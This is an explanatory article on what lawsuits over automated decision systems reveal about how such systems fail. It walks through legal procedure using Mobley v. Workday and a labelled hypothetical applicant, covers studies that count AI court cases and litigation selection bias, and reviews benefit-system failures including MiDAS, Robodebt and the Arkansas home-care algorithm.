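# What lawsuits over algorithmic decisions reveal about how AI systems fail

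## What is a lawsuit over an algorithmic decision?

A lawsuit over an algorithmic decision challenges a decision about a person that software made or helped to make. Job applicants have sued over screening tools, borrowers over automated mortgage underwriting, people with disabilities over the formula that set their care budgets, and people misidentified by face recognition over their arrests. Most of these plaintiffs rely on laws much older than the software. *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching* (Barcott, 2024) lists arrest, housing and hiring cases and notes that most rest on statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fair Housing Act.

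The cases also provide evidence of how such software fails. Companies and agencies seldom publish their errors, but a court can order them to hand over records and answer questions under oath. Richardson, Schultz and Southerland (2019), in *Litigating Algorithms 2019 U.S. Report*, called litigation "a valuable tool for understanding the concrete and real impacts" of flawed systems. The strength of this evidence depends on who makes a claim and at what stage of the case. An allegation is a party's account of what happened, not yet tested by a court, while a finding is what a judge, jury or official inquiry has decided is true after weighing evidence.

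### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, using fixed rules or a model learned from data. It can be very simple. In an Idaho Medicaid program for adults with developmental disabilities, an assessor interviewed each person once a year and typed the answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which calculated how much the person could spend on services. When a lawyer from the ACLU, a civil liberties organization, asked how the spreadsheet worked, program officials said the method was a trade secret. The ACLU sued, and within a couple of weeks the court told the state to release the method.

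The systems at the complicated end of the range are models whose rules nobody wrote out. A developer trains such a model on past examples, and its scores depend on numerical weights set during training. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* on state agencies' systems gives the example of a generative AI tool that ranks résumés. The tool counts as an automated decision system even though a state employee, relying on the rank, advances or rejects each applicant. The two ends of the range require different evidence. Anyone who has the Idaho formula and a person's answers can recompute that person's budget. The code of a trained model explains much less, so an expert usually has to run the model on many cases and compare the results.

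Legislators define these systems differently. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, excludes spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning. A Washington definition collected by the privacy group EPIC also excludes spreadsheets, but only if they do not automate, aid or replace a decision. Idaho's spreadsheet would probably fall under both definitions because it produced the budget figure itself, though a lawyer could dispute this. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, warned that poor definitions let systems escape scrutiny and may leave people without legal redress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* raises the opposite concern, that very general wording covers systems with no real effect on people. A study of failures needs a broad definition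 because one bad formula can cut the budgets of everyone in a program.

An algorithmic decision usually involves two organizations. The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the system. The deployer is the employer, landlord, insurer, agency or other body that uses it to make decisions about people. One organization can be both, such as a bank that writes its own lending model.

### One rejected applicant, from complaint to verdict

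Suppose that Marian Kopec, a 57-year-old payroll clerk, applies at midnight for a job at a hospital chain and is rejected forty minutes later. Six more employers that use the same screening product also reject her. Her case is invented, but it follows the steps of a US federal lawsuit. A real case, *Mobley v. Workday*, illustrates several of those steps. Derek Mobley, an African-American man over 40, sued the human-resources software company Workday in California in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

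Kopec's lawyer starts with a **complaint**, which sets out the harm, the defendant's part in it and the order that Kopec wants from the court. Most complaints are open to the public through PACER, the federal courts' online records service, according to a guide for journalists on the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts. The lawyer may describe the software in confident detail, but Kopec has never seen it. She knows only when the email came, what her qualifications are and what the vendor says in its marketing, so the rest is inference. Judges are careful to mark what is only alleged. In the July 2024 ruling in Mobley's case, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, Lin uses the word "allegedly" even when stating that Workday provides human-resources services. The defendant's written answer is worth reading next to the complaint, because the defendant must respond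 to each allegation, and any point it admits is no longer in dispute.

The vendor may first file a **motion to dismiss**, a request to end the case early because the complaint, even if true, states no valid claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls this a legal "So what?" The vendor can also argue that Kopec lacks standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The judge generally assumes Kopec's factual allegations are true and does not examine the tool. If she defeats the motion, it means the conduct she alleges would be unlawful if it happened. Neither a win nor a loss at this stage establishes whether the tool did what she alleges.

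The court ruled against Mobley in January 2024 but let him amend his complaint. According to the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), one gap in the original was that he had not alleged whether the tools screened applicants using the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. A rejected applicant has no obvious way of knowing this. In July 2024, the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the blog, the court held that Mobley had "plausibly alleged" this, which is a judgment about the adequacy of his complaint.

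Two rulings in 2026 show this more clearly. In March, by Bussing's account, the court dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with asthma and cancer because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the tools could detect those conditions. The plaintiffs rewrote the complaint to allege that the software could infer illness from proxies, meaning factors that stand in for a trait the system does not measure directly, such as employment gaps and past medical leave. In June the court let the claim go ahead. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, pointed out that Workday had disputed only the plaintiff's permission to add the theory, not its substance. Neither ruling tested whether the software can infer illness.

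In **discovery**, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Kopec's lawyers may now see scoring records, internal emails and the vendor's own test results, and they can question its engineers under oath. This is often the best evidence in the case, because employees wrote much of it before anyone sued. Outsiders see little of it. According to U.S. Courts, the press has no right to discovery material that the parties have not filed with the court. Judges can also forbid the parties to disclose what they have gathered, or seal filings that contain trade secrets. The parties also fight over what the vendor must produce, and some records may no longer exist. To prevent that loss, California has required employers since October 2025 to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, under rules announced in the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council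 Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Most of what the public learns from discovery comes from excerpts that each side picks to help its case and attaches to later motions.

Kopec may also want to sue on behalf of other applicants, which requires **certification**. A class action is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. Federal age claims use a collective action, which each person must opt in to join. The judge considers whether the applicants' situations are similar enough for their claims to be decided together, for instance whether one tool screened them all the same way. Whether the tool discriminated is decided later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, a collective action has two steps: a preliminary certification that allows discovery about the group, and a stricter review afterwards. Mobley's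 age claim passed the first step in May 2025.

Certification can bring out facts about scale. Labor and Employment Law Insights, another legal blog, reports that Workday said in its filings that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the relevant period. A company's figure in a court filing is more trustworthy than a plaintiff's guess, but this one counts rejections that passed through the platform, and employers' staff may have made many of them without any AI feature.

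After discovery, either side can ask for **summary judgment**, a ruling without a trial on the grounds that the important facts are undisputed and the law clearly favors one side. Outsiders often learn the most about the software at this stage, because both sides file expert reports, testimony and internal documents. If the judge denies the request, a real dispute remains and neither side has won. If the judge grants it, the ruling rests on facts that the losing side could not effectively contest. Those facts are not quite findings, because the judge has not weighed conflicting testimony, but they are nearly as reliable.

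The Idaho case produced a ruling about the tool itself, which Mobley's case had not done by June 2026, more than three years after he sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho heard a class challenge to the program's system-wide processes, along with claims by 16 named plaintiffs that budget cuts put them at risk of being institutionalized. In March 2016 the court ruled that the state's way of setting budgets violated due process. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Questions and Answers about the Idaho adult DD class action lawsuit*, the state had 90 days to propose four plans, including one to fix the budget tool and test it regularly.

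If Kopec's case goes to **trial**, she must persuade the jury that her claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". Witnesses face cross-examination. The verdict is a finding, but it may explain little about the software because jurors often answer only a few short questions. A judge who tries a case without a jury must state specific findings of fact, in writing or aloud on the record, and those are usually more informative. Either kind of finding covers the version of the tool, the period and the people in that case.

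She is much more likely to reach a **settlement** or see the case end on a motion, since the vast majority of federal civil cases finish before trial. In a settlement, the defendant typically pays or promises something without admitting anything, and the terms may be confidential. A public settlement at least shows what the defendant agreed to change. The fair housing group Open Communities alleged that the landlord Harbor Group had used an AI system to turn away renters with housing vouchers. In January 2024, according to Barcott, the two sides entered a two-year consent decree, a settlement in the form of a court order, with regular reviews of the system's replies to prospective tenants. Although the decree documents the reviews, it is poor evidence that the allegation was true.

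### What a plaintiff must prove, and against whom

The kind of claim decides which facts come out, because discovery reaches only matters relevant to the claims and defenses in the case.

*Discrimination.* Kopec can sue the employers, and also the vendor if the court treats it as their agent. Tenants and borrowers have similar claims against landlords and lenders. To prove disparate treatment, Kopec would have to show that a defendant intentionally treated her differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. She could prove it without showing motive, but she would need statistics on how the tool treated different groups.

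*Due process* is the constitutional duty of US government bodies to give notice, reasons and a fair hearing before taking away something a person is entitled to. The defendant is normally an agency or its officials, and a private vendor usually can't be held liable. The plaintiff must show that they had an entitlement, such as a benefit already granted, and that the procedure didn't adequately protect it. An unexplained benefit cut can violate due process even if the software calculated it correctly.

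Someone injured by an automated car can sue for negligence against any party that owed them a duty of care, but must prove that the party's carelessness caused the injury. A product liability claim is brought against the manufacturer or seller and requires a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings. In many states, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness for a product liability claim. Courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product.

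A patient can sue an insurer for *breach of contract* if it fails to provide what the policy promised. The patient must prove the promise, the breach and the loss. People rarely have a contract with the vendor, so they can generally bring this claim only against the deployer.

*Consumer protection and credit reporting.* State consumer laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and a private plaintiff usually has to show that the practice caused a loss. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. A plaintiff suing over an error must typically prove that the report was inaccurate, that the company didn't follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and that this harmed the plaintiff.

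### Regulators' cases and public inquiries

Regulators can often demand documents before they sue, and they don't have to wait for an injured person who suspects that software was involved and can afford a lawyer. Many of their cases also end in settlements. In 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that Facebook's advertising system kept some users from seeing housing ads because of protected traits. Barcott reports that the settlement required Meta to drop one advertising tool, build a new system for housing ads and accept outside compliance reviews until June 2026.

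Regulators' priorities also change with governments. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims.

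Under Colorado's new act, by contrast, only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to notify people and explain adverse decisions. If a violation seems fixable, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The public may therefore learn of some failures only through the attorney general's annual report, which must include the number of these cure periods offered. People can still sue for discrimination under existing Colorado law, and the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer.

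A government sets up a public inquiry to find out what went wrong. The inquiry's members can often summon witnesses and compel documents, and their published conclusions count as findings. They do not award damages, and in Britain the Inquiries Act 2005 bars them from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. They can ask much broader questions than a court can. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise welfare debts, examined how officials had designed the scheme, what legal advice they had received and why it ran for years.

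## How representative are the lawsuits of the harm AI does?

Nobody keeps a full count of the harm AI systems do. Hilbert (2026) writes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that "every report is a floor rather than a measurement." Researchers have counted court cases instead, and in two US counts about one case in twenty involved discrimination by algorithms. That figure depends heavily on who sues and how researchers search for cases, so it is a poor guide to how often software treats people unfairly.

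### How researchers count AI cases

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched GovInfo, the US government's online archive, for federal court opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning in their first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559 from 2006 to April 2026. The team worked out its categories by hand on small batches, had the language model GPT-5 label the rest, and checked 50 of the labels.

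Discrimination and equity accounted for 22 of the 559 opinions, or 3.94%. The paper also gives the share as 4.69%, which is 22 out of 469, a total it describes only as "relevant cases". The two totals differ because of one category, opinions about AI used in the court process itself. The category has 217 opinions in the text, but its 27.08% share in the table works out to 127 of 469. Most of these opinions concern people who filed AI-written documents with a court, which has little to do with decisions about jobs or benefits. Without these 217 opinions, discrimination makes up 22 of 342, or 6.4%.

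For *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation* (2025), Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni used Westlaw, a commercial database that also covers state courts, and added search terms such as "algorithm" and "automated decision". They retrieved 661 documents, dropped 62 as not really about AI and 252 as duplicates, and kept 347 cases. Algorithmic bias accounted for 19 of these, or 5.5%. The largest category was cybersecurity and data breaches, with 116 cases.

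The 5.5% of cases classed as algorithmic bias are only part of the litigation over automated decisions. Hiring tools can also fall under employment automation (33 cases), policing and sentencing tools come under criminal justice (37), and public agencies' systems have their own category (6). A case can belong to several categories, so the four together cover between 37 and 95 cases, or 11% to 27% of the total.

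*Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025) describes AI on Trial, a more international collection of 500 court and administrative rulings from 39 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States. Assunção classified each case by hand and included it only if AI played a direct or significant part. The largest groups were the legal profession's own use of AI (92 cases), intellectual property (56) and government agencies' use of AI (49). Despite this stricter rule, the collection includes *Ross v. United States*, an animal cruelty case in which judges cited ChatGPT to help decide what counts as common knowledge.

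The number of AI lawsuits can vary several-fold depending on which cases are counted. In Brazil, a survey by the law firm TozziniFreire found 711 rulings in which AI came up at some stage, but AI was the direct cause of the claim in only 140, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilians are winning court claims for AI failures, including on facial recognition*.

### Court cases and reported incidents

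Yu and Hutson also compared the court opinions they studied with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Discrimination and related harms made up 14.88% of the database's entries in March 2026, with 115 incidents of unfair discrimination or misrepresentation and 32 in which a system worked worse for some groups than for others. The paper compares this with 4.69% of court opinions, so discrimination appears to be about three times as prominent among incidents as in court.

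Much of that gap arises because the two collections differ in what else they contain. Intellectual property disputes make up 28.79% of the 469 opinions, while the closest category in the incident database has two entries. Without those disputes and the opinions about AI in the court process, 207 of the 559 opinions remain, and 22 of them (10.6%) concern discrimination. Nine more discrimination opinions would bring that share level with the incident database's. The comparison is weak evidence that courts neglect discrimination in particular, because the numbers are small and a single coder matched the two sets of categories.

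The incident database is also a skewed sample. Raghupathi and colleagues point out that such collections depend on media coverage and voluntary reports, so they contain too many famous failures and too few routine ones. These collections can also list one system many times. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025) notes that AIAAIC, another incident repository, links several incidents to nH Predict, a tool at issue in the health insurance lawsuits.

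### How harms drop out of the count

Search terms can exclude relevant cases. Yu and Hutson acknowledge that they may have missed opinions that use words such as "algorithm" or "automated decision system". A search like theirs could easily miss the ruling on Idaho's Medicaid budgets, since the software was a spreadsheet and the dispute was about due process.

Many more lawsuits never produce an opinion to search. Siegelman and Donohue (1990), in *Studying the Iceberg from its Tip*, found that 80 to 90 percent of employment discrimination cases filed in federal court led to no published opinion, and that the published cases differed from the rest in predictable ways. Online databases now include many opinions that were never formally published, so the missing share is probably smaller today. But Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020), in *Mapping the Iceberg*, compared published opinions, commercial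 databases and the federal courts' own case files, and found vast differences in which cases and motions were visible in each. The choice of source also affected the parties' measured success rates.

A settlement usually leaves no ruling on the software, and a pending case may not have one yet, so filings can far outnumber rulings. For example, *World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) listed 107 copyright suits against AI companies in February 2026, but only seven decisions on whether training AI on unlicensed works was legal.

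The law also determines which harms people can sue over. Face recognition and similar technologies appear in 25 of the court opinions in Yu and Hutson's dataset, and 23 of those involve privacy. Illinois lets people sue companies for collecting their facial geometry without consent, which gives lawyers a clear claim to bring. A false match, in which a system wrongly identifies two faces as the same person, can do far more damage, but the victim has to find out about it and sue under a law that fits the harm much less well. For other harms there may be no claim at all. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale make up 8.5% of the incidents and have no clear counterpart among the opinions.

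These filters can greatly distort a count of harms based on lawsuits. Suppose that in one year software wrongly cuts the benefits of 10,000 people and wrongly rejects 10,000 job applicants. Everyone who loses benefits gets a letter and notices the missing money, but few applicants learn that software was involved, so they file far fewer lawsuits.

| | Wrong benefit cuts | Wrong job rejections |
|---|---|---|
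| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who sue | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lawsuits | 100 | 10 |
| Share of lawsuits with a written opinion | 30% | 20% |
| Opinions | 30 | 2 |
| Share of opinions that say "artificial intelligence" | 1 in 3 | all |
| Opinions found | 10 | 2 |

A researcher who treated these 12 opinions as a sample of the harm would conclude that benefit cuts made up 83% of it, when the true share is half. The keyword search happens to reduce the distortion here, because without it the ratio would be 15 to 1. Anyone who knew the rates could work backward to the 10,000 in each column, but nobody knows what share of harmed people sue, since those who never suspect anything leave no record. Class actions complicate the count further, because if the benefit recipients sued together, their 100 lawsuits would become one.

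### Which disputes reach a judgment

Once people have sued, the cases that end in a judgment are not a fair sample of the rest. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that litigated disputes are "neither a random nor a representative sample of the set of all disputes." In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. If the estimates are close, both sides do better by settling and saving the cost of a trial. They go to trial only if

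*P*ₚ − *P*ₔ > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *P*ₔ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* is their combined cost of settling, and *J* is the damages at stake. If the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement, they go to trial only when their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

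Differences that large arise mainly in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which the plaintiff sees the case as exactly borderline and puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50%, while the defendant reads the facts a little more favorably to the defense and puts it at 16%. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial in the example above. In a very weak case, the same difference in reading the facts gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about two points, so the parties settle. They also settle when the plaintiff is almost certain to win. The most obvious failures of a system may therefore be among the least likely to produce a judgment.

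Klerman and Lee conclude that later research has largely confirmed this basic point about selection. Priest and Klein's better-known prediction, that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of trials, has found much less support. Some of the best evidence of selection comes from a study of medical malpractice in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one. The bias ran the other way in private criminal prosecutions from the thirteenth century, where juries found defendants guilty in 82% of litigated cases and 37% of settled ones. A study of New York City cases found little or no selection by value.

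The malpractice pattern seems more likely for algorithmic decisions, because the defendant usually knows much more about the system than the plaintiff does. In one model that Klerman and Lee discuss, a plaintiff who cannot tell how strong the case is makes a single settlement offer. Defendants who expect to lose accept it, and the more confident ones keep litigating. If vendors and deployers behave this way, judgments will make their systems look better than they are. It is hard to say how strong this effect would be. About two-thirds of US cases settle, and judges end many others on motions, some of them over arbitration clauses, immunity or standing, without considering how the system worked.

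### The objection that these systems are not AI

Many of the systems in these lawsuits follow fixed rules, so it is fair to ask whether their failures reveal anything about AI. Raghupathi and colleagues excluded automated systems with no learning or adaptive component, which would rule out Idaho's spreadsheet. Yu and Hutson included MiDAS, which flagged possible fraud in unemployment claims and which they describe as an automated "logic tree". They also included the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59, an age limit that a programmer could write in a line or two. The company settled without admitting the allegation.

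The objection has some merit. A fixed rule does only what its author wrote, while a trained model can pick up patterns that nobody chose and that its developers cannot easily find. A case about a bad spreadsheet doesn't help us estimate how often that happens.

The usual reply is that many failures come from human choices that matter whether or not the software learns. Hilbert traces AI systems' outputs to people's decisions about what the system should optimize, what data it learns from, where it is used and who checks it afterward. One of Hilbert's examples is an algorithm that helped decide which patients received extra care. Its designers used past health care costs as a proxy for medical need, so the Black patients it selected were sicker than the white patients it selected. A spreadsheet that ranked patients by past costs could have produced the same bias.

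Human review raises similar questions for both kinds of software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a visa refusal that involved Chinook, a tool Canadian officials used to speed up immigration processing. According to Assunção, the court upheld the process because a human officer had made the final decision. The court would have faced the same question about the officer's role if a trained model had prepared the file.

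The reply is convincing when the evidence shows that bad data or careless review caused the harm. Hilbert's argument establishes that people make choices at every stage, but we need the record of each case to determine which choice caused a particular failure.

### What court records add

Court records are much more useful for learning how a system failed than for estimating how often systems fail. An incident report typically begins with a news story, and its author may have only the victim's account and a company's statement. A lawsuit adds sworn testimony, internal material such as Idaho's budget formula, and an opponent with a strong reason to challenge the victim's account.

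Litigation can also reveal decisions that the people affected could not see. In the lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a machine learning model allegedly flagged a passenger's ride as high-risk, and the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, according to Yu and Hutson. A passenger would be unlikely to know about the score without the company's records. Internal data can also cover everyone the system processed, including people who never complained, so an expert can sometimes use it to calculate an error rate, which is impossible from a list of reported incidents.

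Incident databases have one clear advantage in that they can include near misses and harms that the law does not recognize, while a negligence claim generally requires actual harm. If a hospital discovers a dangerous error in a new tool and stops using the tool before any patient is hurt, the episode might appear in an incident database but is very unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

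## How did faulty rules and data cause mass errors in public benefits?

A benefits agency applies the same rules to everyone in a program, so one mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone traces the cause. In Michigan and Australia, agencies assumed people had earned their wages evenly over several months, then accused them of fraud or billed them for debts when these averages did not match what people had reported. Arkansas and Idaho cut disabled people's care using formulas the recipients had no practical way to check. In Tennessee, a new computer system mixed up people's records and ended health coverage for some who were still entitled to it.

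### MiDAS and unemployment fraud in Michigan

In 2011, Michigan's auditor general estimated that mistakes and fraud at the state's unemployment office had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The office had missed overpayments and fraud as claims surged during the Great Recession. From October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. MiDAS decided more than 20,000 cases with no staff involvement.

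The most common error the agency later identified came from comparing records that covered different periods. Claimants reported their work and wages by week, but the agency took the wages an employer had paid over a three-month quarter and spread them evenly across its weeks. For example, a roofer might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Dividing $6,000 by 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so the roofer appears to have hidden wages in every week of the claim.

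MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. By December 2016, the state had rechecked some of these findings, all of them fully automated, and 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Wage averaging accounted for 72% of these reversals, almost 5,000 cases. In another 5%, the claimant had not been overpaid, which rules out fraud.

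The U.S. Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed any case that relied on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often failed to do. Some claimants whose cases were reversed may have hidden work, but the agency had no adequate proof of that when it penalized them.

Michigan Public (2022) later reported that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, which is probably too high. The agency's figure of 40,000 counts everyone in the roughly 50,000 cases under review, including cases in which it upheld the accusation. If the two reversal rates hold for all the cases in each group, about 34,000 of the 50,000 accusations, or two in three, were wrong.

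Grant Bauserman received one of these accusations. He had collected unemployment benefits until March 2014, and that December the agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund the next June. He sued on September 9, 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its accusations "null and void" and later returned his money. This history comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), which took the complaint's allegations as true on the state's motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs also alleged that the agency's questionnaires did not explain its suspicions, and that it sent them only to online accounts. The second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, missed the agency's messages because he had stopped using his account when his benefits ended.

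The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015, but the state fought Bauserman's lawsuit for seven years. In 2019 the state supreme court limited the potential class to people who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In July 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October, and a court gave preliminary approval the following January, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). Claimants also sued contractors that worked on MiDAS. Since Bauserman's due process claim never went to trial, the best evidence of how badly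 MiDAS failed is the state's own review.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme used income averaging, which meant dividing people's annual incomes from tax records evenly among two-week periods. It then compared the results with the income people had reported while claiming benefits.

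A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and nothing in the second half. She claims benefits only in the second half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so all 13 of her reports look false. To see what debt this could produce, we can assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

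| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assigned by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit payable on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

Thirteen fortnights at A$400 add up to a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing. The tax record is accurate, but her benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, and an annual total doesn't show when she earned the money. Averaging is reasonable for someone with a steady wage, but an expert who prepared a report for the royal commission on Robodebt wrote in The Conversation that it was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students were at particular risk because the academic year and the tax year start and end at different times.

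When the figures differed, the government asked the person to explain why. It recorded a debt against anyone who did not supply enough information, and could collect that debt from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. People might have to find payslips from jobs that had ended five or more years earlier.

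*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging.

Officials had received warnings about this before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 noted the department's advice that the law would have to change. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. It also said the government would not change how it assessed income, which the royal commission found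 was false.

Individual appeals exposed the error too. The tribunal that heard benefit disputes rejected averaging in many decisions, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance decisions on social security. Publishing the tribunal's rulings against averaging would have made it much easier for other people with debts to find and rely on them.

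A class action began in November 2019 and settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the plaintiffs' lawyers had not received during the lawsuit. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew of or recklessly disregarded the risk of harm. Two class members sought to appeal the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a new one.

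Beach approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the 2021 payments, and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The judge called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and considered the misfeasance case stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems had become well known. That claim was never tested at trial, but the royal commission did make findings about what officials did.

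Eligible people who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750, generally without further proof. Those who repaid nothing can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, as can people who suffered psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death. People get nothing if the government calculated their debts from information they supplied, even if an averaging letter prompted them to supply it.

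SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said fixed payments were expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. Omni Bridgeway, which funded part of the litigation, was awarded a A$35 million commission. It has appealed, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

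### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much help disabled people needed. The state's Medicaid program, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays caregivers to help them bathe, eat and move around. For about seventeen years, state nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to set the weekly hours of care. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to the algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs.

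The state supreme court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017) describes how the department decided how much care each person received. A nurse asked 286 questions, and software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 tiers. The department gave each tier a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier, even if they thought the person needed more help.

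Seven people with severe disabilities sued in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%. Peggy Sanders, who had heart failure and chronic lung disease, went from 48 hours a week to 21. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, testified that after losing more than half of her hours, she had to remain in soiled clothing and went without food because she could not prepare meals. The trial court relied on her testimony and the other plaintiffs' sworn statements in finding that the cuts had caused irreparable harm, and the supreme court agreed.

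The Associated Press (2018) reported that the program had about 8,000 recipients. By May 2016, RUGs had reduced hours for 47% of recipients and increased them for 43%. A reduction does not prove an error, since nurses may have given some people too many hours and others too few. The department could not show whether the new hours were better. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours for each tier. According to the guide, senior officials also testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could.

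There was also evidence that the software applied the method incorrectly. During a 2016 federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client, according to Legal Aid. The Verge reported in 2018 that the vendor had used a version that failed to account for diabetes, and that faulty coding for cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong hours, in most cases too few. These errors are more informative than the 47% figure because they show that some people got the wrong hours even under the rules the software was meant to follow.

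The courts ruled mainly on notice. In the federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, a recipient named Ethel Jacobs won on the notices she had received, but her other claims failed. In the state case, the department's formal notice of its new rules did not mention RUGs, and a letter to recipients said they would "continue to receive the same services". The trial court temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs under RUGs, and the state supreme court upheld that order in November 2017.

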